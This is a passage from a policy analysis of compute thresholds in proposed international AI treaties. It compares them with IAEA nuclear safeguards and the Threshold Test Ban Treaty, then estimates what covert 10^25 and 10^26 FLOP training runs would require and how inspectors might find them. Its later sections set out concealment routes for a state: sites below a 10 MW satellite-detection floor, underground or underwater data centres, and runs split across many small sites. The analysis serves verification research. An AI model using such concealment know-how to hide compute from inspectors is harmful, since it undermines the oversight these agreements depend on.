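The four proposals without a number are reports by Akash Wasil and colleagues, Ben Harack and colleagues, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. They describe verification methods and don't specify the rest of the agreement, including its threshold. Scher is also the lead author of the draft with the lowest limits in the table, so someone who leaves the number out of a methods report may still have a view on what it should be.

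### How far the numbers migrated

Belfield's plan is the clearest case of an international proposal taking its number from domestic law. Belfield cites the laws and keeps both their 10^26 figure and the national offices that administer it. Researchers had already used the figure as an example in the July 2023 paper on frontier models, which Belfield also cites, before it appeared in law.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the EU and American rules, but mainly to support using compute as the measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite the rules as a precedent but take no number from them.

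*A Narrow Path* is among the proposals that use a legal figure without stating a source, at least judging by how the ControlAI briefs explain the licence. The EU Act became law after Miotti proposed 10^21 and before the 10^25 figure appeared, so it may have influenced the change, but the industry's growth would explain it equally well. By 2024, a threshold of 10^21 would have required a licence for almost any language model, including many that students train.

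Miotti's and Aguirre's 2023 proposals based their compute thresholds on ChatGPT and GPT-4, not on existing law. The 2025 draft on superintelligence also sets its own figures instead of adopting the EU's, even though the EU's duties were already in force when it appeared.

A common source explains some of the matching thresholds better than borrowing does. Aguirre started from estimates of GPT-4's training compute, and the EU's negotiators probably lowered their threshold to cover the same model. Bilge's threshold for a ban, 2.5 × 10^25, is just above the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, though this may be a coincidence. ChatGPT had a similar influence on proposals for a threshold of 10^24. Hacker proposed that number for the AI Act in December 2023, two months after Miotti had proposed it for a worldwide ban, and both had models of ChatGPT's generation in mind.

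*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests another route to the same three figures. It places 10^26 above the frontier, where capabilities are hard to predict, 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous, and 10^24 below it, which is the most cautious choice but might burden developers unnecessarily. An author could use this scheme to choose a number based on how cautious they want to be, without consulting any law. But the scheme was out of date when it appeared in March 2025, because by Epoch AI's estimate Grok 3 had passed 10^26 the month before. Authors who keep using the figures after the frontier has moved are more likely to be following a convention, which the laws have done much to establish.

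The proposals are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. Miotti and Bilge each wrote a treaty in 2023 and then worked together on *A Narrow Path*. Miotti's policy paper cites Aguirre's essay, and his treaty draws on Bilge's. Otto Barten wrote one paper with Scholefield and another with Koopmanschap. When two of these plans share a figure, their authors may have read each other's work. This could explain why *A Narrow Path* and the 2025 version of Aguirre's essay use the same pair of numbers. Neither domestic law contains the upper number, 10^27, so they could not both have taken it from there.

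### From a filing to a hidden run

A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU must notify the Commission. If Al Ramiah and colleagues intend a ban at 10^25, their pause would make the same run illegal. When they published the proposal in June 2025, a dozen developers already had models above that threshold, and a ban would have prevented them from training successors as large as the models they were selling.

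Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building enforcement into the hardware. A secure processor beside each chip would count its operations and pass a digital receipt to the next chip along with the results, so that the total could be traced back to the start of training. The run would halt at its authorised limit. This hardware would need several more years of research. A developer might also evade the limit by splitting a large run into smaller ones that each stay under it, so they want inspectors to compare records across sites. The EU also has to add up compute from several stages, but it leaves the calculation to the company, which risks a fine if it lies.

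Authors also disagree on whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under Miotti's treaty, states would meet yearly in Geneva and would be expected to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it still covers only a few companies. Both positions are sensible, the first for a ban and the second for a reporting rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the threshold to fall when a model matches earlier performance with less compute, and they cite the EU's delegated acts as a quick way to change it. Most pressure on the European Commission, however, has been to raise the threshold.

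By default, a treaty's compute threshold also becomes its detection target. Miotti's treaty calls for detecting "undeclared or secret facilities with large concentrations of advanced hardware" but does not specify how large. It defines advanced hardware as any chip that can be used to build a system above 10^21 FLOP, including the single H100 from the earlier example. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose surprise inspections of sites suspected of exceeding the compute threshold. Sites of very different sizes can reach the same total compute, so inspectors cannot tell from the threshold alone which ones to suspect.

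Most of the proposals that set a compute threshold include fewer methods for finding a hidden training run than those that don't. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted methods for locating undeclared computing sites into eight kinds, including satellite images, power records and whistleblower protection. They found none of the eight in Aguirre's essay or the Pause Button proposal, though the Pause Button proposal briefly suggests satellite and energy monitoring. *A Narrow Path* includes three, and the four reports without a threshold include between four and seven each. The exception among proposals with a threshold is the 2025 draft on superintelligence, which sets the lowest limits and includes six.

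## How a detection target is set: the example of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit detection targets since the late 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use, a system known as safeguards. Proposals for AI agreements often take this system as a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists its bookkeeping, inspections, cameras and satellite images as a frequent reference point, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a "vital role model". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. The IAEA also had to decide how large a violation its methods should be able to catch.

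### From one bomb to eight kilograms

A state under full safeguards may not divert any nuclear material to a weapon, but no inspectorate can notice the loss of every gram. The model agreement that the IAEA's board drew up in 1970 sets a narrower objective, the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", and leaves both terms undefined. An advisory group of technical experts worked on them for several years. It proposed values in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* by the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005). In an early-1980s account of safeguards, the IAEA acknowledged that such values "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and depend partly on policy.

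Safeguards are meant to prevent a state from building its first nuclear weapon, so the calculation starts from the amount of material needed for one bomb. The IAEA took its estimates from a 1967 United Nations report: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium consisting almost entirely of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Both figures include the metal a bomb-maker would lose in processing and machining. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so if the UN's experts had a similar design in mind, they allowed for losing almost a quarter of the 8 kg.

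These amounts became the *significant quantity*. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is three times as large for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. The table lists the quantities, the time a state would need to make bomb parts, and the deadlines that the IAEA listed in the 2001 edition of the glossary.

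| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
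| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran calculated that one significant quantity of uranium enriched to just under the 20% dividing line would yield about three significant quantities of weapon-grade material.

### A deadline and a probability

The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on the time a well-prepared state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. Unless it has concluded that a state has no secret nuclear activities, it assumes that the state has every necessary workshop, has practised on substitute metals, has finished the bomb's non-nuclear parts and lacks only the nuclear material. Cochran considered the resulting 7 to 10 days for metal realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

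The deadline is looser. In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, and by 2001 the goal was a month. One difficulty is that a complete count at a processing plant requires the operator to stop work and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than 7 to 10 days, so a plant that had to do this every 10 days would never produce anything. Inspectors fill the gaps with cameras, seals and partial counts. Cochran objected that a month is too long to catch a prepared state before it has its bomb parts, and too short for diplomats to stop it. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, says the agency in practice gives the quantity goal more weight than the deadline.

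The remaining parameter is the probability of detection. Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they take a random sample, whose size they calculate with this formula:

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

Here N is the number of containers, β is the risk the inspectors will accept of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity.

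Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to collect 8 kg. Inspectors have to measure 438 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones, 160 for a 50% chance, and 55 for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses these three probabilities as its high, medium and low levels of verification. It also limits the chance of a false alarm, usually to 5% or less, because inspectors have to investigate every apparent loss.

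The 90% figure applies only to the sampling. In the early 1980s the IAEA could not calculate how much cameras and seals added to the chance of detection, so it could not give a probability for a whole plant. It wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state set on building a bomb would prefer another route, such as openly leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice.

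The IAEA now plans its inspections for each state as a whole. It combines the three parameters in what it calls a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

### Secret routes and imprecise instruments

To set these targets, IAEA analysts map every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form, without judging whether it intends to. A route might begin with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with unreported processing at a declared plant and end in a secret workshop. This approach grew out of reforms in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in states already under safeguards.

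The analysts also assume that the state will try to hide the diversion. It might falsify records, replace real fuel rods with dummies, or borrow plutonium from another plant on the day of an inspection. The IAEA can counter borrowing by inspecting several plants at once, so that the state cannot present the same material twice.

Inspectors' instruments are still sometimes too imprecise to meet the target. At a reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, and the IAEA aims to notice if even one is missing, though an assembly contains less than one significant quantity. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, they rely on measurements with an error of about 1%. Cochran gives the example of a small plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium. An error of 0.5% to 1% is 4 to 8 kg a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so their error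 could hide a bomb's worth of plutonium about every month. A large declared stock of AI chips presents the same difficulty.

The IAEA responded by adjusting the goal for the plant without changing the significant quantity. At a few plants processing low-enriched uranium, it accepted a goal of up to five significant quantities. It justified this partly on the grounds that a state would need to take further steps to obtain weapon material, each giving inspectors another chance to detect diversion. AI treaty drafts that use the treaty limit as the detection target have no separate goal to relax.

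### The objection that eight kilograms is too much

The best-known criticism of the quantities came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) asked the IAEA to cut them about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They estimated that even the Nagasaki design would explode with a force of about 1 kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT) with only 3 kg of plutonium in its core. A more skilled designer could get the same result with 1 kg, and American designers had tested devices with 1 to 2 kg in 1951.

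They also argued that the target should be lower than the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb, because a state can take a little from each of several plants. They added that inspectors should assume the state has access to advanced technology, because much of the necessary knowledge had become public.

In their estimates, the amount of plutonium needed also depends heavily on the choice of bomb. For an explosion of 20 kilotons, about the size of the one at Nagasaki, they thought a state with little expertise would need 6 kg. With an allowance for losses, this is close to the IAEA's 8 kg. The IAEA's figure suits a crude copy of the 1945 bomb but is much too high for a small bomb or a skilled designer.

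The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He said a lower figure could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency spent on inspections. The industry also objected to the cost it would face. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., whose business was extracting plutonium from used fuel, expected plants to need entirely new instruments and suspected the critics of wanting to shut the industry down. These replies explain why the figure stayed at 8 kg, but neither Kyd nor Meigs defended it as an estimate of what a bomb requires.

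Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, disputed the need for a lower figure. He agreed that expert designers could manage with less plutonium but doubted that terrorists could. His argument is reasonable for stolen material but applies less to the IAEA's figure, because its inspectors monitor governments.

The IAEA formally answered in a letter of September 1994 that repeated reviews had found no sufficient reason to change the values once cost and the availability of weapon technology were taken into account. It added that the chance of detection does not drop to zero below 8 kg, as the store of 1,000 cans shows. Inspectors who measure 438 cans to catch the loss of four have a 44% chance of catching the loss of one, which is 2 kg. But if the IAEA adopted the 1 kg figure and still wanted a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to measure 900 cans, precisely enough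 to notice one that was only half empty.

Thirty years later, the IAEA still uses the same quantities. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, close to the compromise figure the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1994. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it doesn't have the money to do. A target derived from a physical harm can therefore become as hard to change as a round number in a statute, though critics can still use the derivation to show where the figure is wrong.

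The derivation also depends on who is cheating. The 8 kg figure is based on a first bomb, and the IAEA acknowledged in the early 1980s that a single significant quantity would mean almost nothing in a state that already had nuclear weapons. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this an open question for a proposed treaty on weapon materials, because some of its parties would already hold large stocks. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face a similar question, since a secret run of 10^25 FLOP adds little in a country whose companies have trained many larger models.

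### One limit and several measurements

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty kept its limit separate from what its monitors could detect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, banning underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. Each side monitored the other mainly by recording the seismic waves from its tests.

By the late 1980s, seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor explosions above about 10 kilotons, well below the 150-kiloton limit. Estimating the size, or yield, of an explosion was harder than detecting it, and *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from that period, calls yield estimation "remarkably contentious". The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) therefore treated the smallest explosion that monitors could detect and the accuracy of their yield estimates as two separate questions.

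The geology of the test sites caused much of the trouble. Some rock carries seismic waves better than other rock, so the same explosion can look larger at one site than at another. In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct for this, and Soviet tests that American specialists had put at around 300 kilotons now appeared to comply with the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but OTA's review reported in 1988 that statistical studies of Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

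The treaty came into force only after the two governments had found better ways to measure yield. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, had judged remote seismic estimates too inaccurate to verify compliance and described an American alternative that measures the shock wave close to the explosion. The two countries tried such methods in joint experiments at each other's test sites, and the treaty was ratified in December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the final rules provide for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. The parties also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article.

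Inspectors of AI data centres could face the same argument about size. They might know where a cluster is and still disagree with its owner about whether it has performed 8 × 10^25 operations or 1.2 × 10^26.

### Four properties of a detection target

A detection target is derived from a harm. The IAEA based its 8 kg figure for plutonium on the amount needed for a bomb, though critics think it assumed the wrong kind of bomb. The United States and the EU did not base their training-compute thresholds on what a model could do. The American figure began as an example in a research paper, and the EU probably chose its figure to cover GPT-4.

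The safeguards target also assumes an opponent who will choose the best hidden route. Domestic AI rules rely on a company with a known address to count its own compute, and neither threshold allows for a developer who hides its chips.

A detection target includes a deadline. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations have none, because a developer could reach either total in a week or in a year. The EU's two-week limit for notices applies to companies that file, and it sets no deadline for inspectors to find a company that does not.

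Finally, a detection target includes a probability. The law sets a threshold of 10^25 but does not state how likely officials should be to discover an unreported model above it. Without that figure, a government cannot work out how many inspections it needs, whereas the IAEA can work out how many cans of plutonium to check.

### A stock that inspectors can weigh

The comparison weakens because plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while compute is used up over time. If a state removes 8 kg of plutonium, every later count will be 8 kg short until someone puts it back or falsifies the records. When the IAEA's findings are ambiguous, it can have a plant repeat its full inventory, which is slow and expensive but often resolves the ambiguity.

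Inspectors cannot tell how a chip was used by examining it, because one that spent 90 days on a prohibited training run looks the same afterwards as one that spent them on weather forecasts. Nuclear work, by contrast, tends to leave particles on surfaces, which inspectors can collect with a cotton cloth and analyse long afterwards. Training leaves records that its owner can delete and a model that its owner can copy. Inspectors can count the stock of chips, but owning chips is legal under most proposals, and the violation lies in how the owner uses them. To detect it, inspectors would need either to have a continuous and trustworthy record of use or to arrive while the run was still going.

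The detection deadline matters more for compute than for plutonium. A state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into a weapon, which gives inspectors time to detect the diversion. A secret training run is itself the violation, so inspectors have at most the length of the run plus any post-training to detect it.

The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, whereas the physics of a plutonium core has not changed since 1945. If better algorithms go on halving that compute every nine months, it will fall tenfold in about two and a half years. A compute target derived in the IAEA's way would therefore need a new calculation every few years, while the IAEA has kept its 8 kg target for almost half a century.

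## What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP runs would look like to inspectors

Inspectors trying to find a hidden training run have to search for the chips, building, electricity and cooling it needs. To know what size of site to look for, they first have to convert a limit in FLOP into a number of chips running for a number of days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains why inspectors should account for chips rather than a developer's other inputs. Electricity has many uses, so tracking it would mean prying into activities unrelated to AI. Training data and algorithms take up so little space that a state could hide them almost anywhere. AI chips have fewer uses than electricity, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

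Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. More than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to non-AI work, so inspectors who focused on buildings would visit many that contain no AI chips. But tracking works best for chips that have yet to be made. For the millions already sold, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors will have to search for hidden sites when an agreement begins.

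### Chips, days and megawatts

The table shows how long each run would take on H100s, calculated with the hardware formula at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. It gives times at full speed, which no developer achieves, and at a third of full speed. The last row is for Google's TPUv7, a newer chip.

| Cluster | 10^25 FLOP at full speed | 10^25 FLOP at one third | 10^26 FLOP at full speed | 10^26 FLOP at one third |
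|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s (about 1 MW) | 116 days | 347 days | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 12 days | 35 days | 116 days | 347 days |
| 100,000 H100s (about 100 MW) | 1.2 days | 3.5 days | 12 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 TPUv7s | 5 days | 15 days | 50 days | 151 days |

At one third of peak speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 350,000 H100-days and a run of 10^26 about 3.5 million. To finish in a year, a state needs about 950 H100s for the smaller run and 9,500 for the larger. To finish in three months, it needs about 3,900 or 39,000.

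The power figures assume one kilowatt per H100, the round number that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Real sites need more because servers, network switches and cooling also draw power. Scher and Thiergart put a site with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, of which the chips use less than half. On these estimates, a 10 MW site holds about 6,700 to 8,300 H100s.

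The times in the table are probably too long for a modern run because they are based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the same chip with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Using that speed halves every time in the table, so 1,000 H100s at one third of peak speed would finish a 10^25 run in about six months.

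Newer chips shorten the times again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* rates a TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even so, a cheating state might well use H100s, since it could have bought them years before any chip register existed.

### What satellite images can show

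Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for a detection floor near 10 MW includes a test of Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so a floor of 4 MW would fit the results equally well.

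The result also provides little information about false alarms. Inspectors searching a whole country would need to know how many factories and warehouses the program flags by mistake, because somebody would have to check each one.

A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 MW of electricity into heat. Operators usually remove that much heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Yet the site needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore stands out.

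A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of even smaller sites, down to clusters of 16 H100s.

To build its public database of AI data centres, Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its analysts usually start with a lead. In one case they read in the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi. They scanned images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Inspectors looking for a secret state project would have no newspaper report or familiar company design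 to work from.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the database as covering 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of global AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage is low partly because the analysts focus on the largest sites, and a government could search harder. But the owners of the sites they look for mostly make no effort to hide them. The analysts warn that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. A site ten times the size of Koopmanschap and Barten's floor could therefore be missing from the best public list, even though an analyst who saw an image of it would recognise it at once.

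Some sites well above 10 MW also lack the usual outdoor signs of cooling. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

### Power records and missing chips

Electricity records can narrow the search, if inspectors can get them. Chips in training run day and night, so a data centre draws an almost constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company can easily notice a constant 10 MW load, but many other customers have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many in China. Paper mills, chemical plants, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and American officials have identified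 137 mining sites in the United States.

Inspectors looking for a 1 MW site would also have to rule out cold stores, large hospitals and telephone exchanges. Scher and Thiergart compare the power use of a site with 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes, and consider it too low to reveal the site.

The other approach is to count chips that nobody can account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. This was possible because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American firms hold over 70% of global AI compute. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, and research laboratories.

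Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million, a figure they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is far too loose to rule out a run at either threshold, because a million H100s at one third of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in three and a half days. To rule out a 10^26 run that lasts a year, investigators would have to account for all but about 9,500 of the 20.2 million chips, or 99.95% of them. For a 10^25 run of the same length, they would have to account for all but about 950.

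Knowing who owns a chip is also less useful than knowing where it is. Epoch AI does not track which country the chips in its ownership figures are in, and it counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, whoever uses them. A government could also take chips from a company whose purchases are on record. One per cent of the chips Epoch AI attributed to China could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about a month, if they were as fast as H100s.

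### Sites that a state hides on purpose

The 10 MW floor could be higher for a state that hides its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment and that their estimates for it are very uncertain. The floor could also be lower, because the single analysis behind it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't rule it out below that.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. Power records would not reveal a site that generates its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more, so some governments already know how to supply a site of this size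 without the grid.

Teague and colleagues studied one of these options in detail, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They concluded that a rich state could supply power and cooling but would struggle with repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common faults require somebody to unplug or clean a part by hand. The team therefore considers underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than underground ones or data centres disguised as factories. It does not rule them out, because a government that cares more about secrecy than cost could install many spare parts in advance.

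Repairs matter on land too. A hidden site needs technicians who visit often, and each of them could tell someone.

According to Teague and colleagues, the best time to find an underwater site is during construction, when shipyards build the capsules and specialised vessels lay the cables. The same is true of new buildings on land, where satellite images show cleared ground and half-finished roofs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s finishes a 10^25 run in 35 days, which is very little time to notice a site, choose it for inspection and get there, but construction gives inspectors months more. A state that installs its chips in an existing warehouse would avoid much of that exposure, and it would need only 2,000 square metres.

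A state could also hide an undeclared cluster inside a data centre that inspectors already know about. Satellite images would not reveal it, because inspectors expect to see cooling towers and power lines there. Baker and colleagues distinguish this problem from finding a standalone site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

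### The scale that the methods are meant for

Researchers who design verification methods mostly focus on large violations. Baker and colleagues limit their study to "large-scale" compute use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They leave out smaller activity because detecting it would require inspectors to intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and to use more precise instruments.

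The definition is deliberately loose so that it can change with the industry, but its meaning for H100s can be estimated. Three thousand H100s running for three months at one third of peak speed perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, so a 10^25 run is near the lower edge of what the study covers and a 10^26 run is well inside it. But the same study suggests that a higher cut-off, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, may be more practical. Two hundred thousand H100s would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in three months at the same speed, so a regime with that cut-off would not target runs at either threshold.

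Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. To detect the first, they suggest measuring the energy that reaches a data centre and converting it into FLOP, but they warn that such a coarse measurement may reveal only large violations. For example, ten thousand H100s drawing 10 MW for 35 days use about 8,400 megawatt-hours. If the chips drew the same power regardless of utilisation, that reading would fit both a run of 6 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and one of 1.8 × 10^25 at 60%, so an inspector with a perfect electricity meter could not tell whether the developer had crossed 10^25.

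An unauthorised data centre is an easier target, because the building breaks the rules whatever its owner does with the chips. The speed ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, about 10,000 H100s, is close to the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster above that limit would not need to know how long it had been running. The plan's licensing rule starts at about 100 H100s, and inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants to find sites that small.

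### Which runs fit below the floor

A 10^25 FLOP run fits in a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Five thousand H100s, drawing about 6 MW, would finish it in 70 days, and a state that could wait a year would need only about 1 MW. Inspectors would need a tip-off, a gap in the chip records or an unusual electricity bill to find such a site. A treaty could still set its limit at 10^25 FLOP, but inspectors could not honestly promise to detect a single secret run of that size, at least with publicly described methods.

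A 10^26 run is much harder to hide in one place. A site at the floor would need almost a year using H100s and 16-bit numbers, though 8-bit numbers would cut this to about six months. Finishing in three months with 16-bit numbers would take nearly four times as many chips. A state might be able to hide a slow run, but a state in a hurry would have to build a site that inspectors have a fair chance of finding.

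The state could instead divide the run. Scher and Thiergart describe twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each, training one model together. Each site would draw about 6 MW. Developers already train across several data centres, though not yet across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state would accept extra costs of, say, 30%. If dividing the run required 30% more computation, the twenty sites would finish a 10^26 run in about 45 days.

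However, dividing the run among several sites makes it harder to hide. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding any one small site before the run ends. A state that uses a single site for a 10^25 run has a 90% chance of escaping detection. A state that needs twenty sites for a 10^26 run escapes only if inspectors miss all of them, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, if the chances are independent. They are not, since one defector might know all twenty addresses or one good disguise might work everywhere, so the 12% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that an inspectorate with weak methods could deter a 10^26 run much better than a 10^25 one.

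A state might also split the run evenly between a hidden site and unreported work at a declared one. To cover this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each search at about half the overall limit. Under a 10^26 limit, inspectors would then look for hidden runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which 5,000 H100s can finish in a year, so the site would again be below the floor.

These sizes will shrink even if the thresholds stay the same. The evidence for the floor concerns heat and electricity, so the floor is in megawatts, and the computing power per megawatt keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with the computing power of 199,000 H100s, whose equipment draws 237 MW. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At today's ratio, 10 MW of equipment at Omaha has the computing power of about 8,400 H100s, and at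 the projected ratio it would have that of about 23,000. A site with 23,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^26 run in five months, or in about eleven weeks with 8-bit numbers.

Scher and Thiergart cite a longer-term trend in which chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If this continues, in about five years a 10 MW site will perform ten times as many operations per second, and a 10^26 FLOP run will be as easy to hide as a 10^25 FLOP run is now.

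## Why a reporting number can miss covert training by a state

Faster chips are only one reason why 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP may serve inspectors badly. The wider case against using a reporting threshold to find secret training runs has four premises:

1. The threshold does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.
2. The rules for counting compute assume that the developer files an honest return.
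3. Regulators have reason to raise a reporting threshold over time, while inspectors who want to prevent a fixed level of capability have reason to lower theirs.
4. A company that hides a run risks a fine, while a state may be willing to spend billions on hiding one.

Each premise has a serious objection, and some survive better than others.

### Capable models below both thresholds

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released later that year for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier when released, and their training compute was below the European and American thresholds.

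DeepSeek's newer models are close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or well below it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those figures is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That total leaves out post-training, and only 3 × 10^23 FLOP more would take the model past the threshold, so V4-Pro probably falls under the EU's rule. It is still far below 10^26 FLOP, and DeepSeek places it three to six months behind the best closed models.

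A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model with 16 billion active parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Before post-training, the new model matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with less than half the training compute. A thousand H100s running at a third of peak speed could do this training in five months, at a site drawing about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the detection floor.

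These models are better evidence of capability than of danger. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on standard tests of AI agents but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Helping with biological weapons, one of the harms named in Biden's order, probably depends on such knowledge. A state that can download a model also has no need to train it in secret. Treaty inspectors should worry instead that somebody can now train a model this good with so little compute, and that the next one of the same size will be better.

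### How fast the compute requirement falls

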